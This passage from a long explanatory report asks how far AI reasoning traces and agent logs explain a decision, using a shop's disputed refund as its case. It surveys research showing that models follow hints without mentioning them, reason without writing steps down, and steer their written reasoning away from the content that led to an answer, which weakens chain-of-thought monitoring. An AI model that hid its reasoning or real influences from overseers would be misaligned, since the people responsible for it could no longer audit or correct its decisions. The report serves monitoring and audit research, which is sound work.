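| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 42.5% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 30% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% |

The researchers concluded that the content of the thoughts had little influence on performance. That fits the three GPT models, but the content seems to have mattered a great deal for Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test. It completed only 18 of its 60 chores with the stock phrase, down from 34.

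The experiment also altered only the examples, not the thoughts that the models wrote during the game, so it cannot show whether a particular thought led to the action below it. Closer to that question is the study's measure of how often a model followed a thought with a move that the game did not allow. This happened after 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's thoughts and 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These models often failed to turn a thought into a workable action, so an auditor should not assume that an action carried out the thought above it.

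### Hints that native reasoning does not mention

Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for omitted causes to models with native reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata, and checked whether a model that followed a hint mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model rewarded for exploiting hints during reinforcement learning used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

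*CRoS* (2026) spells out how such a score works. The denominator counts only cases where the model dropped its original answer for the one in the hint. The numerator counts those of them where the reasoning also acknowledges the hint's influence. Young's own experiment, on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, shows the calculation:

1. Young put 498 questions to each model without a hint, and then again with each of five written hints. That makes 498 × 12 × 5 = 29,880 runs with a hint. (A sixth hint only rearranged the options, and Young left it out of this score.)
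2. In 10,276 of those runs, the model switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong. The switching rate is 10,276 / 29,880 = 34.4%.
3. In 7,161 of the switches, another model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate is 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%.
4. The other 3,115 switches went unacknowledged. They make up 30.3% of the switches and 10.4% of all runs with a hint.

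Acknowledgement rates varied widely by model and by type of hint. The best model acknowledged 89.9% of the hints it followed and the worst 39.7%. Models usually admitted to using an answer that the prompt said came from unauthorised access (79.4%), but much less often to following a professor (53.9%) or an answer they had supposedly given before (35.5%). The two lower rates matter more for the shop, because its agent is more likely to give in to a pushy customer than to find a stolen answer key.

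The measured rate also depends on the judging method, so neither 25% nor 70% is a fixed property of a model. A different procedure, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave a rate of 82.6% for the same runs. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main judge gave a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could not reproduce the original R1 figures either. On the same transcripts, an older judge model found much less acknowledgement than a newer one and came close to the original figure.

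When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, an auditor also can't tell whether the model followed the hint or ignored it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading hint, often without mentioning it.

### Native reasoning compared with prompted steps

Despite these failures, native reasoning may still be better evidence than the old scratchpads. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared reasoning models with models without reasoning training. When the cue was unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, compared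 with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B. These were the largest gaps in the study, so the typical advantage is smaller. The gaps fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that training puts less direct pressure on native reasoning to look good.

The advantage is in the text that closed providers withhold. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword match does not show whether the model relied on the hint or only mentioned it, but with a gap this large, a developer who receives only the answer will miss most of these references.

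Redwood Research reran the test on 30 models, including closed models from 2026. Anthropic had written in several model reports that its newer models hardly used such hints, but Redwood found that every model still followed some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, Redwood could read only summaries of the reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summarizer removed it.

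### Tests inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its computation as well as its text. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its internal values at the positions of the written steps. They ran the model on the same question with and without a chain of thought. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the values at those positions with values from the run without a chain of thought. If the answer depended on those positions, the replacement should lower its probability.

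Overwriting anything can disturb a network, so they did the same at an equal number of random other positions. Leaving aside adjustments for very small effects, the score for a layer is

index = max(0, D_steps − D_control) / (D_steps + D_control),

where each D is the fall in the log probability of the reference answer. Suppose overwriting the steps lowers it by 0.9 and the control lowers it by 0.3. The index is then 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. An index of 0 means that the steps mattered no more than random text.

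On a set of yes-or-no questions, the index was close to 0 in most layers of most models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model trained to reason, averaged 0.082 across its layers. Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks that training, averaged 0.0065. The index was near 0 almost throughout on questions about popular misconceptions, and tended to be higher on arithmetic problems with several steps.

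A low index does not prove that a model ignored its steps, because the network may have copied the steps' content to other positions in an earlier layer, where this method would miss it. The models were also small, and the published profiles for the yes-or-no questions cover only 20 prompts each. The comparison between models is more informative than any single score.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer internally with when its written reasoning states that answer. After each step, they converted the network's internal values into probabilities for the next token and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer by that point. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal signal and the text agreed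 at only 61.9% of steps.

A mismatch is not necessarily a fault, because reasoning usually states its conclusion at the end, and a model that finds the answer early might use the remaining steps to check it. However, 58% of the detected mismatches were steps that hardly changed the internal signal, and most of these steps came after the model had settled on an answer.

Li and colleagues also replaced the text of such steps with other text, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. When they cut the reasoning off at such a step, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut it off at a random point. Much of this text therefore looked like deliberation but had little effect on the answer. Three language models that saw only the text usually put these steps in a different category, so the steps were hard to identify by reading.

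Reasoning training changed the kind of mismatch between the written reasoning and the model's internal signal more than the amount. Li and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a version trained on R1's output. The share of mismatches from idle steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, but the share where the internal signal strongly contradicted the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. All nine models in the study had 32 billion parameters or fewer. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it would not detect when a model had settled on a wrong one.

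### The argument from necessity

Models seem to depend on written steps most when a problem is hard for them. Lanham and colleagues saw this with algebra, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues with longer arithmetic. Emmons and colleagues (2025) used this idea to defend the chain of thought as evidence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain this defence and then criticise it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

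According to Emmons and colleagues, the well-known failures came from tasks that the models could solve without writing anything, so the text could be a justification for an answer that the network had already computed. On a task too hard to solve without writing, the model needs its intermediate results in the text because, as Korbak and colleagues argued, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. Such text is hard to fake, because a model that writes down a false intermediate result will then calculate with it.

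METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a similar idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The hints in earlier tests gave the answer directly, so a model could use it without mentioning it in writing. METR wrote 131 clues, many of which took some work to solve. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR also addressed a flaw in tests that use correct clues, which is that a model may get a question right on a second try without using the clue. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of multiple-choice questions twice without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had included a clue, those 16 could have looked like cases of hidden clue use. METR therefore used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model had failed ten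 times in a row.

METR distinguished two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This meets only the relaxed standard, because the model shows the calculation but gives a false source for it.

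The models were unreliable under the strict standard, even on hard clues, but under the relaxed standard METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. A separate model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3% of the cases where the original model had used one and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases where it had not. METR concluded that reasoning can be very informative without being a complete account.

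This is strong evidence about complex reasoning, though the setting was artificial. METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the models had no training in hiding them. METR still expects simple influences to be missing from the written reasoning, such as when a model takes a protected characteristic into account while reviewing a CV.

### A necessary text with a missing cause

Bürger and colleagues found that facts the reasoning doesn't mention can influence a model's answer even when the model needs its chain of thought. They gave models difficult diagnostic cases, including some of thyroid disease, and counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one fact about the patient at a time. The patient's sex had influenced the diagnosis in at least 19% of the correct answers that required written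 reasoning, and one clinical attribute had done so in at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the reasoning steps a task requires from those a particular influence requires. A model may have to write out a conversion of laboratory values before it can make a diagnosis. It can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about it. The written reasoning is necessary for the diagnosis but omits one of its causes. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable only if the influence itself takes many consecutive steps to work out, as METR's clues did.

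The shop's dispute depends on a small judgement. A plan to defraud the shop over several orders would probably take enough work to show up in the reasoning. But the model can react to the customer's tone without working anything out, so the tone could sway it towards a refund without appearing in the reasoning, even if the model did need to write down the 41 days.

### One decision in a complete log

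These experiments produce rates, while an auditor usually has a single case. Suppose the shop reruns the refund 100 times with the customer's original message and 100 times with a calmer version that states the same facts. The agent approves 70 refunds in the first set and 50 in the second. Bürger and colleagues use this kind of comparison to calculate the smallest share of approvals that the tone must have influenced:

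(70 − 50) / 70 ≈ 29%.

The calculation assumes that, with the original message, the agent would approve without the tone's influence no more often than it approved with the calmer message. Even if that is true, the shop cannot tell from the calculation whether the approval on 13 April was among the 29%. Bürger and colleagues say the same of their own results, which describe a model's reasoning across many runs and cannot establish what caused an individual answer.

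A logged scratchpad was a complete record of the text that the harness passed from turn to turn, but it did not prove what caused a decision. The shop could use it to hold the agent to a stated reason, and could also test that reason. For example, the shop could change "a grinder that stops is faulty" to "a noisy grinder is not faulty", run the agent from that point and see whether the refund still went through. If it did, the sentence probably had little to do with the decision. With an encrypted block, the shop can still vary the customer's message, but it cannot read or change the sentence.

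## Reasoning that is never written down

The shop could test the sentence about the faulty grinder only because the model had written it. A model can also make such a judgement inside its layers, without it appearing in any scratchpad, summary or decrypted block. Researchers have begun to measure how much work models can do this way, and the amount rose sharply in 2026.

### Several steps in one pass

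Suppose the shop's agent has to say at once whether 13 April is within 30 days of 3 March. Lower layers could work out that the dates are 41 days apart, and higher layers could compare that with 30. The model would output only "no". The 41 would exist briefly as a pattern of internal values, which the harness never receives.

The number of layers in a model limits how many reasoning steps fit into one pass. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, and a single step may take up several. Models have still become good at working through multiple steps without writing them down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) includes a test with chains of up to ten look-ups, each depending on the one before. Without writing down the intermediate results, GPT-5.5 got 63% of the chains right, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got all of them right.

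### Why meaningless tokens can help

A network runs its layers at every token in its context, and later tokens can use the results. Any text between the question and the answer therefore lets the network compute at more tokens before it answers, even if the text is only the numbers from 1 to 100. Researchers call irrelevant text like this filler tokens.

Filler gives the network room to do several computations in parallel, such as the 16 single-digit products involved in multiplying two four-digit numbers, none of which depends on another. It does not allow a longer chain of steps, as written reasoning does by feeding each result back into the bottom of the network as a token. Filler is the same for every question, so it carries no result back, and the longest chain is still a single pass through the layers.

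Wei et al. and Lanham et al. replaced reasoning with dots and found no benefit, but newer models do benefit from such filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) traces this change through earlier work. In 2024, Pfau et al. found that filler helped on tasks with parallel parts, but only after special training. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt showed that recent leading models could benefit from filler without such training.

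### Counting to 100 before answering

Baherwani and colleagues, who call unwritten reasoning "invisible reasoning", looked for three signs of it:

- Accuracy rises when the model gets filler tokens.
- The size of the gain depends on which filler it gets.
- The most useful filler differs from model to model, which makes it unlikely that the meaning of the words is what helps.

They tested 13 models on multiplication of four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and in one version the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between every question and its answer. These are some of the results:

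| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

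Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic, but this result is also one of the least certain. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers place the filler in the model's reply themselves, so the answers they could count may not be typical. The same applies to GPT-5.5. Its score without filler is more striking than its gain, because it suggests that the model could already do nearly all of these calculations without writing anything.

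How much filler helped depended on the kind of filler, the model and the task. On multiplication problems, counting helped Claude Opus 4.5 more than any of the 16 other kinds the researchers tried, but it did nothing for Qwen3-235B on the same problems. On a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B, and lists of animals helped much more than Fibonacci numbers.

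Baherwani and colleagues then trained simple programs to read the correct answer from Qwen3-235B's internal values at the filler positions while the model worked on the code task. From layer 15 upwards, this worked better with animal names as filler than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. Information about the answer had therefore built up at the positions of words unrelated to it.

But in another of their tests, the gain on some multiplication problems remained even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from using information from the question. The network can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so some of the benefit must have another cause, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention.

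They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal. The system prompt told it to answer "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd, so the model had to check this before writing the number. It followed the rule in 33.5% of the odd cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was as accurate as before. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules. An auditor with the full log would see the rule in the system prompt but no trace of the check.

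These tasks are artificial, and filler helps much less than a written chain of thought does. Baherwani and colleagues also failed to train a lasting form of the ability into Qwen3-235B. They still expect developers to pursue unwritten reasoning, partly because short outputs cost less to produce. Keeping the steps unwritten would also protect a provider from distillation better than encryption does, since a competitor cannot copy steps that are not in the text.

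### Measuring unwritten work in human minutes

The no-CoT time horizon measures how well a model reasons without writing any steps. It is the time people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time under that restriction. This time indicates how hard the problems are, while the model itself answers immediately.

To estimate the horizon, researchers give a model many problems with known or estimated human solving times and fit a curve to its results:

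p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s).

Here p is the success rate corrected for lucky guesses, t is the human solving time, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

One fit for GPT-6 Astra has a horizon h of 18.7 minutes and a slope s of 0.554. On that curve, the model solves 80% of problems that take a person a minute and a half and about 26% of problems that take two hours. Because the slope is so gentle, a 19-minute horizon doesn't guarantee that the model will solve a two-minute problem.

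OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result of a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Astra before its release, using competition mathematics. AISI published a second estimate in December, which was about 40 minutes according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study of what models can do without written steps, gave its own estimate in September, based on a wider range of tasks.

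| Estimate | Problems | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, September 2026 | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.6 minutes |
| AISI, December 2026 | Mathematics | About 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |
| *Think Fast* team, September 2026 | 31 sets of short-answer tasks | 8 minutes to 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes | GPT-5.5: 3.0 minutes |

AISI warned that contamination may have inflated its September figure. If Astra's training data included some of the problems, or close copies of them, the model may have reproduced memorized answers. The *Think Fast* estimate falls in the same range but does not rule out contamination, because its tasks are also public.

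That estimate has its own weakness, because the tasks had become too easy. On the original 31 sets, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, far longer than most of the problems tested. The *Think Fast* team therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, starting at four hours, it would have been 43 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes. When a reader asked what evidence justified the assumed failures, the team answered that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles and that success on day-long tasks without any written steps would be very surprising.

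The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 sets, by an average of 19.5 percentage points across all of them. Scores rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, from 64% to 89% on PhD-level science questions, and from 28% to 92% on one set of abstract visual puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's competition mathematics score by another 12 points.

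The estimates in minutes are rough, but the jump came earlier than *Think Fast* had predicted. Using data up to April 2026, the paper projected that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Control over the written part

Models are also gaining control over the reasoning they do write. CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in lowercase or avoiding a particular word. Researchers test this because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't tailor its reasoning to suit a reader either.

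OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, and the score is the share of reasoning texts that comply. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly, and longer reasoning lowered the score.

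Reinforcement learning also reduced controllability, which fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training in one small open model. OpenAI took these results as good news but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

They had risen by September. Because long reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compared its models on texts of similar length. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, these shares followed the instruction:

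| Model | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI's separate test found a similar gap, with 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 puzzled over the instruction and then named a candidate. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it then gave the right answer. An auditor with the complete raw text would have learned nothing about how Astra reached that answer.

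The model could answer this question from memory and had been explicitly told to write about something else. According to 凤凰网, AISI found in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but that they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do anything similar without being told to.

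The effect of reinforcement learning seems to have reversed. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes this statement and much of the argument that followed Astra's release.

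### The dispute over recurrent depth

The argument was about Astra's architecture. An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once. With recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, the data goes through some of the layers several times before the model produces its next token. If a network has L layers and runs k of them r times, the longest chain of steps in one pass grows from L to

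L + (r − 1) × k.

If a hypothetical 90-layer network runs 30 of its layers three times, its longest chain is 90 + 2 × 30 = 150 layers. The repeats add the depth of 60 layers, but the model has no more parameters and writes no more text.

The technology news site The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra used this technique. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had applied it to part of the model, and it can reduce the computing power each prompt needs. The report caused alarm because Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that monitorability may be fragile, and had asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote that paper.

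Greenblatt called the news possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Gizmodo reported. He accepted that the amount of looping in Astra seemed limited, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would increase it until the model did almost all of its reasoning internally. He had also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

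Pachocki replied that "confused reporting" might start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo noted that he did not deny the use of recurrent depth. Korbak attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both the architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, likewise cited the model's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

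Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first called the news "very bad if true" but later described the change as a minor increase in depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* also accepts that OpenAI used only a little looping, but doubts that intelligence explains the rest. According to the essay, the trend in earlier models would predict a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes for Astra's general ability, well below AISI's figure of 30. It lists other possible causes, including different training data and accidental pressure on the chain of thought.

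The public numbers aren't enough to settle this. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, AISI's horizon grew by a factor of 30.9 / 3.6 ≈ 8.6, while depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, according to Pachocki's statement. This difference doesn't necessarily support OpenAI's position, because a few additional steps can decide whether a model solves a problem at all, so twice the depth could raise the horizon by much more than a factor of two. Pachocki also made no comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. A proper test would compare two versions of Astra that differ only in the loops, but outsiders can't run it.

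### What OpenAI found in November

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader study by Wang, Low and colleagues on how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect no-CoT ability and controllability.

They found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Over N tokens it is

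exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p_i ),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Reducing perplexity is what pretraining is for, so on this evidence unwritten reasoning improves as a by-product of making models better in general.

Some architectural changes also improved it. In September OpenAI's researchers had denied that architecture caused Astra's decline. The study does not contradict them, because a change can matter in general and still have played a small part in one model. But it does support the critics' view that such design choices deserve scrutiny.

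Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, according to the same study. The finding on reinforcement learning fits Korbak's observation about Astra better than the result from March does. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

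*Astra is hard to monitor* had called this the worst case. If loops were the only cause, providers could agree not to use them, but no provider is likely to give up better pretraining.

AISI sees the same trend across the models it tests before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

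### What the full text would still contain

If the provider decrypted an older model's reasoning blocks for the shop, the shop could expect to find the 41 days, the two time limits and some remark about the fault. A model with Astra's abilities does not need to write any of this down. *Think Fast* collected about 71,000 short answers from Astra at a low reasoning setting, with an instruction to reply immediately, and Astra used no reasoning tokens on any of them. OpenAI found that even without such an instruction, Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, which accounts for most of the loss when a monitor reads only the reasoning.

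The reasoning that a model does write down can also be harder to follow. AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, but it was more compressed than earlier models' and had more unclear phrases. AISI expected some of these phrases to make sense in context, but not all.

Models still write down more of their reasoning on long tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex work requires, which fits Emmons and colleagues' argument from necessity. But as the no-CoT horizon rises, fewer tasks require written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that a model may need written notes for a task without needing to write down its purpose, much as Bürger and colleagues' models worked through a diagnosis without mentioning the patient's sex.

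## What the remaining harness log can and cannot answer

A harness that never receives the model's reasoning still builds every prompt, runs every tool and passes on every reply. The shop can log all of this in plain text, and many refund disputes require nothing more.

### A common format for agent logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how software should record its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, a duration and a set of labelled values called attributes. Spans can be nested, so the span for a whole task might contain one for each model call and one for each tool call. Together, these spans form a trace.

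OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes for generative AI, which are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August.

The refund would look roughly like this, with invented values and simplified names:

```
invoke_agent  support-agent, version 12              3.9 s
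    chat                                             2.1 s
        model requested, model that responded
        tokens: 1,900 in, 150 out (120 of them reasoning)
        finish reason: tool_calls
      * system instructions, input and output messages
    execute_tool  look_up_order                      0.3 s
      * arguments: order 5512
      * result: grinder, 180 euros, delivered 3 March;
                change of mind 30 days, fault 90 days
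    chat                                             1.5 s
        model requested, model that responded
        tokens: 2,110 in, 192 out (180 of them reasoning)
        finish reason: stop
      * system instructions, input and output messages
```

The lines with an asterisk are missing unless the developer asks for them. Prompts, replies and tool results are often large and may contain personal data, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says logging software should not capture them by default. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, it recommends storing the content elsewhere with separate access rules and putting only a reference in the span. A shop that kept the default could see that a lookup ran for 0.3 seconds without an error, but not which order the agent looked up.

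The log records the model that the harness requested separately from the model that responded, so an auditor can see when an older model answered in place of the usual one. The log can also include a list of the tools available to the agent, which lets the auditor compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

If the harness fetches the returns policy from a document store, the format recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but not its text. An identifier such as "returns-policy" is of little use if the shop has since rewritten the policy. The blog post *Agent Observability Without Logging Chain-of-Thought* recommends also logging the document's version and a hash. The shop can use the hash to check whether an archived copy is the text the agent received, but cannot recover a lost text from it.

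### One field for two kinds of reasoning

The format has two places for native reasoning. One is the token count, which the April 2026 version of the conventions did not yet list for model calls. The count cannot explain a decision, but readers can use it to find decisions worth examining. If a refund normally takes about 300 reasoning tokens and one took 6,000, something about that case was unusual.

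The other place is a message part labelled "reasoning", which OpenTelemetry's Python library defines as reasoning received from the model. Its single text field can hold either the raw reasoning of an open-weight model or a summary that a different model wrote for a closed provider, and nothing in the part distinguishes them. Someone who opens the log later has to know which provider and settings the shop used to tell whether the text is the model's own.

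The "reasoning" part has no field for an encrypted block either. A harness could put the block in a "generic" part, which accepts any content, but OpenTelemetry plans to remove that option.

Often there will be no text to log. When AISI tested Astra before its release, the interface returned summaries inconsistently, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to OpenAI. AISI noted that this could undermine monitoring that relies on summaries, including its own.

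### The refund, question by question

Suppose the shop did turn on the optional content, and its accountants now have questions about the 180 euros. The answer to each question is either in the log, can be inferred from it, or is lost.

| Question | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The lookup, its result and the reply | Answerable |
| With whose permission? | Nothing in the standard attributes, though some harnesses record approvals | Answerable only if the harness adds it |
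| On what evidence? | Everything the harness sent to the model | Answerable for what the model had, inferable at best for what it used |
| Which alternatives did it reject? | The available tools, and any attempt that failed | Lost, except for failed attempts |
| Did it misread a rule? | The rule and the outcome, in this case and in similar ones | Inferable |
| Did it know that it was breaking a rule? | The rule was in its context | Lost |

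The log is best at showing what the agent did, but the reply "We have approved your refund of 180 euros" does not prove that the customer got the money. *Agent Observability Without Logging Chain-of-Thought* uses a refund to separate what the model proposed, whether a fixed policy allowed it, and whether the payment system carried it out and returned a receipt. A single log entry often blurs these facts. For example, "Agent called refund" would describe two different cases in which the policy denied the refund. If no money moved, the model made a bad proposal and the controls worked. If the customer was paid anyway, the controls failed.

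OpenTelemetry's list has no attribute for who authorised an agent's action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the format serves developers looking for bugs, who need to know which tool ran and what it returned. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent, within what limits, and whether the limits held. A company that must demonstrate human oversight, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would find no event type for a person's approval and nothing to link an approval to the action it covered.

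Individual products already go further. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes logs that show whether the user approved or rejected an action, or the agent started it automatically under existing permissions. An identifier links every event to the user prompt that triggered it. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex records each tool decision as approved, denied or aborted.

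Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes a more general solution for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. In its example, an agent calls a tool named "delete_customer_data", and a gateway between the agent and the tool blocks the call because no rule allows it. The trace then records the action as "deny", the outcome as "success" (because the check itself worked) and the deciding rule as "default-deny". An extra attribute marks this rule as the system's built-in fallback, so nobody looks for its author later. Because the record comes from the gateway's own check, it does not depend on the model's account of what the model was allowed to do.

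The shop can list what the harness sent: its standing instructions, the customer's message, the order and both time limits. This rules out some explanations, such as a false delivery date from the order system. But the shop cannot tell from the log whether the model gave more weight to "sometimes it stops" or to the customer's annoyance. Rerunning the case with a calmer message, as in the earlier comparison, would show only how often the model responds a given way.

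**The log doesn't show which alternatives the agent considered but never tried.** It would contain a failed attempt, such as a call to transfer the case to a colleague. The list of available tools doesn't help much, because the agent may have weighed an unused tool carefully or never considered it. Speakers at the Observability Summit (2026) complained that OpenTelemetry's format records token counts and delays but not why an agent selected a tool. They presented an extension that adds, among other things, a measure of the agent's confidence in its selection. This measure might show that a choice was close, but not which alternatives the agent considered.

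The shop can use the agent's other cases to help judge whether it misread a rule. An agent that believed every return had 90 days would also have approved change-of-mind returns between day 31 and day 90. If the shop finds 40 such requests from the past year and the agent refused 38 of them, a general misreading of the policy is unlikely. The agent may still have misread the policy on 13 April, as it may have in the two cases it approved.

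The log proves that the 30-day limit was in the model's context, a few lines above its reply, but not that the model knew it was breaking the policy. A model that overlooked the limit, one that sincerely believed the complaint described a fault, and one that decided to ignore the policy would all have produced the same lookup and reply. The difference matters to the shop because rewriting an unclear policy could prevent an honest mistake but would not stop a model that understood the policy and broke it.

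### Three monitors and one score

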